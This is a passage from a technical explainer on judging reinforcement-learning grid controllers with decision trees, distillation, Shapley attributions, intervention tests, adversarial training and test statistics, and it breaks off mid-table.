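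A better test would be to train several agents with different random seeds and check whether bus 5 has the highest weight each time. It would be better still to move the inverter to another bus and retrain, because the highest weight should then move to that bus.

The tree shows a possible problem that the setpoint chart alone might not. The reactive-power weights add up to a positive number, so the network's output rises when all the voltages rise together. If a higher output means that the inverter feeds in more reactive power, the agent is pushing up voltages that are already too high. If it means that the inverter absorbs more, the response is in the right direction but very weak. Logemann and Veith don't state the sign convention, so an approver would have to ask for it. The approver would also need to know the steps that come after the network, which the tree omits. The software squashes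 and rescales the output, clips it to the permitted range and adjusts it to what the inverter can deliver at that moment.

The experiment also does not show that the method works for a large control agent, and Logemann and Veith call for tests with more inputs and outputs. The tree has only two nodes and is easy to read because this agent is almost linear. Logemann and Veith also link the readable result to restricting the inputs to a box that spans the simulated states. The box includes voltage combinations that never occurred in the simulation, so it covers more than a recording would, but an emergency could take the grid outside it.

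### Comparing trees after retraining

A neural network that learns from new data can lose rules it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Veith told the University of Oldenburg's magazine that his group's agent detects this by comparing the decisions of its training algorithm with the rules in its earlier decision trees. If they differ, the agent can train on the old cases again, which the group calls rehearsal. Veith says this combination makes learning faster and the results reliable, but the article gives no measurements, and there seem to be no published results showing how large the benefit is.

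Rehearsal trains the agent to match its old tree, so it can preserve a spurious rule as easily as a sound one. Once rooftop solar has moved most overvoltages to midday, a retrained agent should no longer follow the old rule of absorbing reactive power after 21:00. Rehearsal would correct this change as if it were forgetting and train the agent to follow the rule again. An engineer should therefore review the old rules before the agent rehearses them.

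An approver can use the same comparison to see how retraining has changed an agent. Suppose retraining on midday overvoltages changes the example network to y = −12h₁ − 8h₂. The tests are unchanged, so the four regions are the same, and subtracting the old formula from the new one leaves −8h₁. At noon with the voltage 5 per cent too high, the output is now −0.24 instead of −0.08. At 22:48 with normal voltage, it is still −0.6. Retraining has strengthened the response to overvoltage without changing the clock rule, much as the agents in Brown and Young's mazes kept their old preferences.

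Retraining would normally change the tests as well, so the regions of the two trees would overlap irregularly. Linear programming can still determine which regions overlap and find the largest difference between the two formulas in each overlap. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a million pairs of regions to check, which a computer can manage. But for an agent with hundreds of neurons and dozens of measurements, building even one full tree may be impossible.

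## Approximating the agent with a small tree or scoring its inputs

When an agent's exact tree is too large to build or read, an engineer has two easier options. Distillation trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent. Attribution scores how much each input contributed to one of the agent's decisions. Unlike an exact tree, either method can give an inaccurate picture of the agent.

### How distillation works

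Researchers call the trained agent the teacher and the tree the student. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the algorithm that much later work builds on, VIPER. It has four steps:

1. Run the teacher in the simulator and record each state together with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records. The fitting algorithm repeatedly picks the single test, such as "line 11 above 0.9", that best separates the recorded actions.
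3. Let the tree control the simulator, and record the states it reaches together with the action the teacher would have taken in each.
4. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that does best in a separate set of runs.

The third step is included because the student's mistakes accumulate. A tree that switches slightly too late will soon produce line loadings that would never occur under the teacher's control, so the teacher's own runs contain no examples of how to recover from them.

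An older algorithm called DAGGER already worked this way. VIPER's addition is to give each state s a weight:

$$\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher. V(s) is the same quantity for the teacher's own choice, so the weight is the reward lost by taking the worst action. Suppose the teacher's choice is worth 100 in both a calm state and a stressed state. In the calm state the worst action is worth 98, which gives a weight of 2. In the stressed state the worst action leads to a blackout and is worth 10, which gives a weight of 90. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to the weights, so it draws the stressed state 45 times as often as the calm one.

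The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On a version of Pong with seven inputs describing the ball and the paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the teacher's perfect score, and DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the figures were 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

They also constructed an example in which copying most of the teacher's actions is the wrong aim. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. With a time limit of 300 steps, a student that always walks left differs from the teacher in one step and earns nothing, while a student that always walks right differs almost everywhere but finds another prize worth nearly as much. The student that always walks left would still score almost perfectly on fidelity,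 the usual measure of a distilled tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines fidelity as the share of held-out states in which tree and teacher choose the same action.

### Where the tree can mislead

A distilled tree is supported by data only in states that the teacher or the tree visited, so its outputs in other states are guesses. The third step adds states, but they all come from the same simulator and scenarios.

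A tree can therefore have high fidelity and still omit part of the policy. Suppose a teacher absorbs reactive power after 21:00, and at other times only if the voltage is already too high. In the 10,000 training steps of the earlier clock-rule example, a tree with the single test "later than 21:00?" would match this teacher in all but 88 steps, a fidelity of 99.1 per cent. An engineer who read the tree would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores voltage. After rooftop solar has moved most overvoltages to midday, the same tree's fidelity would be 87.75 per cent. VIPER's weights might help the tree match the teacher in the 88 steps, since missing an overvoltage loses a lot of reward. But the weights usually come from the teacher's own estimates of future reward, and in CoinRun those estimates were wrong about the coin.

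The tree can also have faults that the agent doesn't. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A mathematical search for failures then showed that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, though the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others. An approver who reviews only the tree may miss the agent's faults and repair ones that exist only in the tree.

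Distilled trees can also be large. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* had about 1,800 leaves when limited to 15 successive tests, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. A strict size limit can reduce performance a lot or not at all. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) capped its trees at a size of 1,024. On a spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149, but on the running robot the tree scored 5,023 and its teacher 8,898.

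*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) identifies one reason why small imitations do badly. It tested trees with at most eight leaves on a 12-by-12 grid of ice with holes in it. The tree trained with VIPER used some of its leaves to copy the teacher in a region that the tree itself never reached, which left too few to avoid the holes on its own route. It scored 0.19 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. A tree of the same size optimised directly for reward scored 0.68. However, direct optimisation needs a complete mathematical description of the task, and the largest task tried had 2,424 states. The small test power grid has more than a billion configurations, even without counting the loads. A tree optimised this way also has no teacher, so it can't explain an existing agent's decisions, although it could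 replace the agent.

Trees are awkward for continuous settings such as an inverter's reactive power, because each leaf of an ordinary tree outputs one fixed value. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched its teacher on recorded states of a pendulum on a cart. But when the tree controlled the pendulum itself, it jumped rapidly between extreme forces where the teacher had made fine adjustments. A tree that controlled grid equipment this way could wear it out, and there would be little sign of the problem in a fidelity score.

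Researchers have already tried distillation on other infrastructure, at least in simulation. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies it to traffic lights on a corridor of seven intersections in Ingolstadt, using a separate tree to imitate the controller at each intersection.

### A grid agent and its 100-leaf tree

Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled the 219-action agent whose network the opening section described. They recorded only states in which at least one line was loaded above 0.85. For each such state they drew three actions at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different answers. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. The paper describes no correction on states that the tree itself reached. The final test used 100 held-out scenarios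 of three weeks each:

| | Doing nothing | Teacher | 100-leaf tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the teacher's top action | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Choice among the teacher's top three | – | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Scenarios survived in full | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Mean survival, out of 6,048 steps | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 | 4,728 |

The tree chooses a different action from its teacher in more than a fifth of the stressed states and keeps the grid running 22 per cent longer. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher had not finished training and sometimes picked a poor action at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. If so, part of the tree's advantage may disappear when the teacher always takes its top-ranked action.

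The two policies also seem to depend on different measurements. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured the effect. The teacher depended most on the loading of line 11, whereas the tree and the forest depended most on which busbar one element was connected to. By another measure, 14 of the tree's 20 most important inputs were switch positions and only two were line loadings. Dmitruka and Freivalds caution that such rankings are unreliable when inputs are correlated, but the difference is large. The choice of data may have contributed, because discarding every state below 0.85 removes much of the variation in line loading and so makes the fitted tree less likely to test it.

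This tree therefore does not explain the teacher, even though it is readable and performs better. An engineer who treated it as an explanation would conclude that the agent relies on switch positions, and would look for problems in unusual switching states. The teacher's weak points are more likely to involve line loadings, for example a faulty measurement on line 11. The tree's good performance makes it easier to mistake for an explanation, because it gives the reader confidence in a description of a different controller.

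The tree doesn't have this problem if the operator deploys it and discards the network, because the tree is then the policy and its fidelity no longer matters. Dmitruka and Freivalds see it as a candidate for decision support that would still need action filters and contingency checks. In one scenario the tree survived all three weeks but briefly pushed a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. They also warn that rules based on switch positions may fail when the same layout occurs under different electrical conditions.

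The tree may not have learned much. One leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always selects action 147, which reconfigures substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves near the top select action 67, which reconfigures substation 3. A rule that always chose action 147 would differ from the tree in at most 10.4 per cent of these samples. If the test states resemble the training states, that rule would match the teacher at least 67.9 per cent of the time, so the other 99 leaves add at most about ten percentage points of fidelity. The 99.9 per cent figure is also weak evidence of learning, because action 147 may nearly always be among the teacher's top three actions.

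The study's only baseline is doing nothing. It doesn't test an agent that simply applies action 147 whenever a line passes 0.85, which might survive just as long. The forest matches the teacher much less often than the tree does, yet over all 100 scenarios it survived 472,804 steps and the tree 472,802. Two policies that differed in important ways would be unlikely to get such similar results, so their survival probably depends on something they share. If action 147 assigns each element to a fixed busbar, repeating it changes nothing, and the whole policy may amount to switching substation 8 to a better layout once and leaving it there. That would be a useful discovery about this grid, but an engineer could apply the rule without any reinforcement learning. Testing the simpler agent should not take long, because simulating the tree's 100 scenarios took less than 24 minutes.

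### Scoring the inputs with Shapley values

Attribution doesn't replace the agent with anything. It takes one decision and divides the credit for it among the inputs. The most common way to do so uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For input j, out of a set F of inputs, the value is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(s)-f_S(s)\big]$$

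Here f_S(s) is the agent's average output when only the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are unknown. The bracket is the change in this average when input j also becomes known. The fraction averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known. The scores add up to the difference between the agent's actual output and its average output.

Two inputs can become known in only two orders. For the agent that follows the pure clock rule, let the output be 1 if it absorbs reactive power and 0 if it doesn't. The decision to be explained is the one it makes at 22:00 with the voltage too high. If neither input is known, the average output over the 10,000 training steps is 0.125, because 1,250 of them fall after 21:00. If the hour is known, the output is 1, whether or not the voltage is known.

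The remaining case, in which only the voltage is known, depends on how the engineer fills in the hour. One way is to draw it from all 10,000 steps, which gives 0.125 again. The other is to draw it only from steps with an overvoltage. Of those 1,313 steps, 1,225 fall after 21:00, which gives 0.933. The second way leads to these scores:

$$\phi_{\text{hour}}=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.125)+(1-0.933)\big]=0.471,\qquad \phi_{\text{voltage}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.933-0.125)+(1-1)\big]=0.404$$

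The first calculation gives 0.875 for the hour and 0 for the voltage. Both calculations produce valid Shapley values that add up to 0.875. This agent never uses the voltage, but the second calculation gives it nearly half of the credit because voltage usually rises in the evening. An engineer looking for a spurious rule therefore needs the first calculation. However, that calculation feeds the agent combinations of inputs that may be physically impossible, and the agent's responses to them may mean little. An approval file that contains attributions should record which calculation produced them.

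### Attributions in words for a voltage controller

*XRL-LLM* (2026) applies the method to a simulated distribution network with 33 buses. The agent reads the 33 voltages and the positions of four devices, and chooses among nine actions that switch capacitors or adjust transformers. In 50 test runs it removed 90.5 per cent of the voltage violations. The 37 inputs have about 137 billion subsets, too many to average over, so the software estimates the Shapley values from 80 samples per decision.

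A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the three highest-scoring inputs, the state of the network, the chosen action and a briefing on the equipment. It writes a short text for the operator covering the situation, the reason for the action, the expected effect and what to watch. The same model graded the texts on a scale of 1 to 5, with no operators involved. It gave them 4.13 on average, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the bare numbers.

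Much of the quality comes from the briefing. In a separate test under critical load, texts written with it scored 4.23 and texts written without it scored 2.80. The language model can therefore use the briefing to produce a convincing engineering reason for the action, whether or not the agent acted for that reason. The reason may also be unsound engineering. To show the value of the briefing, the paper states that bus 24 is downstream of bus 17, so support at one helps the other, but in the standard layout of this test network the two buses are on separate branches.

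The study tests the scores against the agent. The researchers take a high-scoring bus, change the load there so that its voltage moves towards normal, and solve the power-flow equations again to keep the new state physically possible. They then give the new state to the agent and count the attribution as faithful if the agent's action changes. For the three highest-scoring inputs, the action changed in 52 per cent of cases under light load and 81 per cent under critical load, although another table in the paper gives 74 per cent for critical load.

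This is a better test than most, but it lacks a control. Changing the load at one bus also alters the voltages at other buses, so the action may change because of a bus that the explanation never mentioned. Repeating the test with buses chosen at random would show how often that happens. The paper also tests two other ways of scoring inputs. The weaker one, which uses the slope of the agent's output, still reached 46 per cent overall, compared with 65 per cent for Shapley values. None of these figures covers the written text, which is the only part the operator would read.

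### Plausible attributions for a compressed-air plant

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to run three compressors that supply a tool factory. In a simulation of one representative day, based on measured demand, the compressors used about 4 per cent less energy under the agent than under the installed controller. The agent's inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor.

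The researchers plotted the agent's response as they varied the forecast from zero to far above capacity at fixed pressures, measured how steeply its output changed with each input in 800 random states, and calculated Shapley values for 120 states. Pressure was the most influential input in every set-up, and forecast demand for the next few seconds was usually second, as an engineer would expect of a compressor controller.

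Bezold and colleagues argue that these explanations are faithful because the methods largely agree with each other and with physics. But in one set-up with three compressors, the level of the first compressor ranks above the forecast by Shapley values and below it by slopes. They also add up each input's scores over all the compressors' settings. An input that shifts work from one compressor to another could raise one setting and lower the other, and its total score would then be close to zero. This may partly explain why the compressor levels seem unimportant.

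Judging the scores by their plausibility is a more serious weakness, because an approver most needs a correct explanation when the agent's behaviour is implausible. After five rounds of training, the first compressor's level had the highest Shapley score. Bezold and colleagues call this an incorrect identification, but a barely trained agent may really have depended on that input, in which case the score correctly identified a fault in the agent. A reviewer who dismisses implausible attributions as errors would also dismiss evidence that the agent had learned a spurious rule. The input sweeps are more trustworthy because they record what the agent does in the states they cover.

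### Comparing the three methods

In Vos and Verwer's experiments, an exact copy of the best policy for a robot crossing a small three-dimensional maze needed 68 tests, but a different policy with seven tests performed equally well. In a case like this, the engineer can choose between a complete but long account of the original policy and a short account of a different one. Attribution briefly explains the original policy, but only one decision at a time.

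| | Exact tree | Imitation tree | Shapley attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every state within the stated input ranges | States that the teacher or the tree visited in simulation | One decision, or an average over sampled states |
| Faithfulness | Same output as the network, by proof | Measurable in visited states, unknown elsewhere | Depends on how the missing inputs are filled in; needs its own test |
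| Size | Can double with each added neuron | The engineer sets it, often at a cost in fidelity or performance | One number per input |
| Reader | Approving engineer, mostly through computer searches | Approving engineer, and the dispatcher if the tree is the controller | Dispatcher and investigator |

When the exact tree cannot be obtained, the approving engineer has good reason to ask whether the operator could deploy the imitation tree instead of the network. The tree would need the same tests as any other controller, but its rules would describe completely and exactly what it does. In the one grid experiment described here, replacing the network with the tree did not reduce survival time.

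## Testing whether a rule holds outside the simulator

Engineers can use a readable decision tree to work out what the controller will do in every state, but not whether the regularity behind each rule exists on the real grid. The clock rule looked sensible but failed once the overvoltages moved to midday. To find out whether a rule holds, someone has to change the agent's inputs or surroundings and watch what it does. Attributions are weaker evidence than a tree and may not reveal a spurious rule at all.

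### Networks with a planted flaw

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in image classifiers so they knew in advance what a good explanation should reveal. One task was to judge a child's stage of bone development from an X-ray of the hand. They put a hospital's tag on every training image from one age group, and the network learned to rely on the tag. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm each flaw, they added the signal (the tag, pattern or blur) to images that the network had assigned to other groups. They called a network flawed if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the group with the signal, and sound if it did so for fewer than 10 per cent.

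The tests covered three kinds of explanation: attributions, which highlight influential pixels; concept scores, which measure how strongly a network responds to a concept the user supplies; and rankings of the training images that most influenced a decision. When an X-ray carried the tag, the flawed network's attributions highlighted it, with a similarity to an ideal map of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the sound networks' attributions also partly highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily have raised a false alarm. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

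An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, three of the four attribution methods produced different maps for the flawed and sound networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's guide. But an engineer normally has only one network, with no sound version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The median answers were:

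| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more doubtful about the flawed classifier, but their ratings stopped at the middle of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected it, so explanations seem to help people more with confirming a suspicion than with forming one.

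These results all concern images, and the researchers don't know whether they apply to other data such as time series. A grid agent's inputs are named measurements, so a clock among them would be at least as easy to notice as a hospital tag. If the agent instead infers the hour from many loads and solar plants, that would be harder to notice, like the blur.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, using a computer program instead of a person to examine the explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. The program learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then classified the other 60 as flawed or sound, where guessing would be right half the time. With attributions, it was right in 72 to 83 per cent of cases on one set of images and in at least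 98 per cent on the other, even for images that showed no trace of the signal and came from unaffected classes. People could see nothing unusual in those attributions.

So the information is there, but an approver could not use this method to detect unknown flaws. The program had examples of networks with the flaw it was looking for, and the researchers had to know the flaw to produce them. An operator could use the same method to check for one suspected rule, but would have to train many agents with and without that rule.

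Later work is divided on how well spurious correlations can be detected. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents a method that examines a model's weights. In tests on vision, language and medical tasks, the method found and named spurious correlations without needing counterexamples, but an operator would have to establish separately that it works on a control agent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

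### Attributions and interventions in games

A researcher can test an explanation of an agent's behavior by changing the game the agent plays. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers rarely did this. They searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and collected 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen credited with influencing the agent. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

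They then tested some claims of this kind themselves. One concerned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The maps highlight the area around the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the wall sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel. It depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so it is poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels.

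Their second case resembles the clock rule. In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's own figure. The score rises as the game goes on, and every game runs the same way, so an agent could use the score to look up its next move. The researchers changed only the displayed score, in four ways that included freezing it and replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less under all four, typically because it died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and its small changes correlated only weakly with the loss of reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map had identified a real dependence, but the researchers had to change the score to find out how much that dependence could hurt the agent's performance.

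Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring, but that anything they suggest needs to be tested by experiment. There are seven practical tests for a grid agent, and the later ones generally take more work. All seven have to be run on the controller that the operator will deploy, because a decision tree trained to imitate it may follow different rules.

### Asking for a physical reason

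An engineer can start by listing the inputs each rule uses, with a physical reason for each input and the conditions under which that reason would no longer hold. For the clock rule, the engineer might write that lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and that demand is lowest at night. That reason would no longer hold if something else unloaded the lines at another hour, and writing this down would probably lead the engineer to think of rooftop solar.

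This takes days at most and catches rules that make no sense, such as one that switches a substation because of a load at the far end of the country. It is much worse at catching wrong rules that seem plausible, because people are good at inventing reasons. Atrey and colleagues warn that researchers' expectations strongly bias how they interpret a saliency map. The exercise mainly produces a list of suspect rules, which deserve further tests before anyone rejects them, since a rule without a known reason may be a sound one that nobody has thought of.

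### Changing one input

The next test is to change only the suspect input in a recorded or simulated state and ask the agent for its action again. The hour is the easiest input to change because it isn't an electrical quantity. If someone tells the agent that it is noon when it is really 22:48, every voltage and current still satisfies the circuit equations.

The two-unit network that served as the example of an exact tree outputs −0.6 at 22:48 with normal voltage. Changing the hour to noon moves the output by 0.6, to 0. A serious overvoltage of 5 per cent at 22:48 moves it by only 0.08, to −0.68.

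An engineer can run the same test without access to the network's weights. For the pure clock rule, take the 10,000 training steps and shuffle the hours among them at random. The agent acts in one step in eight, both before and after the shuffle, so its action changes in

$$2\times 0.125\times 0.875=21.9\%$$

of the steps. Shuffling the voltages changes nothing at all. A controller that responds only to voltage would show the opposite pattern.

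Voltage is harder to change because the engineer has to alter a load and solve the power-flow equations again, as the XRL-LLM researchers did, which also changes other inputs. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other things that matter. As a control, the engineer can make a similar change elsewhere on the grid that barely affects the suspect input.

The same difficulty arises if the agent has no clock and infers the hour from demand and solar output. The engineer can then build two states, one with evening loads and no sun and the other with midday loads and full sun, and adjust reactive equipment until their voltages nearly match. If the agent acts in only one of them, it is responding to the daily pattern. This may be acceptable, because an agent that acts ahead of time has to use some sign of what is coming, but the engineer still has to judge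 whether that sign will remain reliable.

This test gives a clear result for one input and one decision at a time. It misses inputs that nobody suspected, and it does not show the effects of a bad response over the following hours. It is also harder to interpret if the agent has a memory, because earlier interventions can affect later results.

### Removing the input and retraining

If the agent does depend on the suspect input, the operator can remove that input and retrain the agent. Delfosse and colleagues did this in Pong to stop agents from relying on the opponent's paddle. Their agents received named quantities instead of pixels, so a user could delete a single relation, the vertical distance between the two paddles, and keep the rest. Grid measurements already have names, so an operator can do the same.

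If the new agent scores as well as the old one, the task didn't need the input, and the operator has lost nothing by removing it. If the new agent scores worse, the input carried information that the other inputs lacked, and the old agent may have used it legitimately. For example, an agent that has to prepare for the evening could have a good reason to use the clock.

Even if the score is unchanged, the agent may still follow the spurious rule by inferring the hour from other inputs. It may also have learned a new bad rule during retraining, so testers have to repeat the earlier tests, preferably with several random seeds. Removal works best when a better signal is available to replace the bad one, as the ball was in Pong.

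### Breaking the correlation in new scenarios

Engineers can also change the world the agent acts in, instead of what it reads. For the clock rule, they would generate scenarios in which overvoltages no longer occur in the evening. Ordinary test runs can't replace these scenarios. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes the Pong agents' shortcut as undetectable in the game they trained on, and *HackAtari* (2024) argues that varying the environment is necessary.

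If overvoltages were as frequent as in the original training data but equally likely at any hour, the clock rule would be right in 77.7 per cent of steps and catch one overvoltage in eight. Never acting would be right in 86.9 per cent of steps. The clock rule scored 98.9 per cent in the original scenarios, so even a short test would reveal the drop in accuracy.

An agent may do poorly in new scenarios simply because they are harder. Blüml and colleagues checked for this by testing their altered games on people, who had practised the originals for only 10 to 15 minutes. A grid operator needs a similar check, and could use a conventional controller that acts on measured voltage. This controller should handle a midday overvoltage as easily as an evening one if the overvoltage is the usual size and the usual reactors are available. If the controller also fails, the operator can learn little about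 the agent from that scenario.

The scenarios also have to be physically consistent, so engineers should change the causes, such as the amount of rooftop solar, and have the simulator calculate the resulting voltages.

These tests show the consequences of a spurious rule over whole days, which tests of single decisions can't. But they break only the correlations that someone thought to break. Randomising many variables at once breaks more of them, but also produces some combinations that will never occur. Even that may not be enough because, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* points out, shifts with unobserved causes can persist in large and varied datasets.

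Many operators will also want to train on such scenarios, and moving the coin during training helped in CoinRun. Operators who do so should reserve entire kinds of variation for testing. For example, an agent trained on overvoltages at noon could be tested on overvoltages at dawn. New scenarios of a kind it has already trained on would have the same weakness as ordinary held-out scenarios.

### A second simulator

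All the tests so far can run in the simulator where the agent was trained, so they share its errors. An operator can look for those errors by running the same agent in a simulator that a different team wrote, ideally with time steps short enough to show what happens within five minutes.

Comparing the effects of single actions is more informative than comparing survival times alone. After each action, the engineer records the line loadings and voltages that the two programs calculate, then ranks the actions by how much the results differ and how often the agent uses each action. Training favours actions whose benefits the original simulator overestimates, so a large difference for an action the agent uses often deserves attention first. Measurements from the last time operators carried out that action may show which program is right.

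A second simulator can reveal errors in the equations, the modelling of protection equipment or the time resolution, but not in data that both programs use. If both read the same incorrect file of thermal limits, their results may match each other but won't match the grid. Likewise, if both use the same artificial weeks as scenarios, the clock rule will pass in both.

### Replaying recorded operation

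To test the agent on recorded operation, the engineer feeds it past measurements from the real grid in order and logs what it would have done, without carrying out any of those actions. This shows how the agent handles noisy, late or missing measurements and combinations of load and weather that the scenario program never produced. It also shows how often the agent would switch something. Replaying a record from last summer would quickly expose the clock rule if rooftop solar had already changed when overvoltages occur by then.

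The record shows only what followed from the operators' actions. If the agent would have split a substation but the operators didn't, the next measurement comes from a grid where the substation wasn't split, and from then on the replay can't show where the agent's choices would have led. One alternative is to start the simulator from each recorded state and let the agent act from there, but this reintroduces the simulator's errors.

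Agreement with the operators is also limited evidence that an agent's rule is sound. Operators absorb reactive power at night too, so an agent that decides by the time of day would match years of good practice. Past records also can't include a new kind of emergency, as the Iberian blackout was when it happened.

### Training against an opponent

Engineers can also leave part of the search for bad scenarios to a second agent. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) proposed this approach, which Eric Veith's group in Oldenburg still develops. Two kinds of agent, attackers and defenders, share one simulated system. The defender's reward rises with the system's performance, and the attacker's rises as performance falls. They have separate controls, do not know of each other and interact only through the system. Human attackers adapt but never do quite the same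 thing twice, and scripted tests don't adapt, so the researchers wanted a test that was both adaptive and repeatable.

*The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture* (Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost, 2020) sets an attacker against a defender on a simulated city grid with 40 loads, five wind farms and 22 transformers. The defender starts with 10,000 coins and loses some whenever equipment goes offline. Disconnecting a transformer also cuts off the consumers behind it, so the attacker can discover chains of failure that nobody programmed. Neither agent is told what its sensors measure. According to the University of Oldenburg, the researchers can now configure the attacker to imitate extreme weather or thousands of smart home devices switching on at once, as well as cyber attacks.

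In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested agents that had won Learning to Run a Power Network competitions against an opponent trained to disconnect power lines. The opponent could act only once every 50 steps and only on about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Each test lasted up to 864 steps, or three days, on a grid with 36 substations.

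One winning agent kept the grid running for an average of 738 steps when undisturbed, 55 with random disconnections, and 35 against the trained opponent. Another winner lasted the full 864 steps undisturbed, 104 with random disconnections, and 7 against the opponent. Random disconnections therefore exposed most of the weakness, which was hardly visible in the competition scores. The scores' ranking of agents was also misleading. In a separate comparison, the first winner lasted 790 steps undisturbed, while the agent that had placed third lasted 451. But against an opponent trained on the third-placed agent, the winner lasted 118 steps and the third-placed agent 186.

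Pan and colleagues then gave the first winner further training with an opponent present. The opponent no longer learned during this stage. The average number of steps survived, out of 864, was:

| Opponent in further training | Test: none | Test: random | Test: random, favouring loaded lines | Test: trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
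| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the strong opponent helped in every test, including the undisturbed one. Extra practice alone can't explain the benefit, because agents that practised against random opponents improved much less. The benefit also carried over to opponents the agent had not trained with. Still, 333 steps is a little under 28 hours, so the improved agent usually lost the grid on the second day. The trained opponent in the test was the same one used in training, and a new opponent that learned to beat the improved agent might well do better.

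An opponent can expose only the weaknesses that its actions can trigger. Suppose an agent follows a clock rule and does not respond to overvoltages at noon. An opponent that could change loads and solar output would probably expose this weakness, because causing overvoltages at noon would increase its reward. An opponent that can only disconnect lines might never expose it.

The opponent also cannot find errors in the simulator's model of the grid, because the simulator calculates both its reward and the defender's. Suppose again that the simulator sets a line's thermal limit 10 per cent too high. When the line's true loading is 1.05, the simulator calculates 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. The opponent gets no reward for causing the overload and the defender gets no penalty for allowing it, so both learn to treat the state as safe, however long they compete. Competing agents do sometimes expose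 other kinds of fault. Veith and colleagues mention a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the agents exposed bugs in the game's physics software. People could recognise those bugs because they knew how objects ought to behave. A wrong thermal limit causes no obviously strange behaviour, so finding it takes measurements or independent data.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent gets through n test episodes without a failure. If the true chance of failure per episode is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

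$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For three-week episodes, the length that Dmitruka and Freivalds used, this gives:

| Clean episodes | Simulated time | Failure rate still possible, per episode | Chance of at least one failure in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 years | 3% | 41% |
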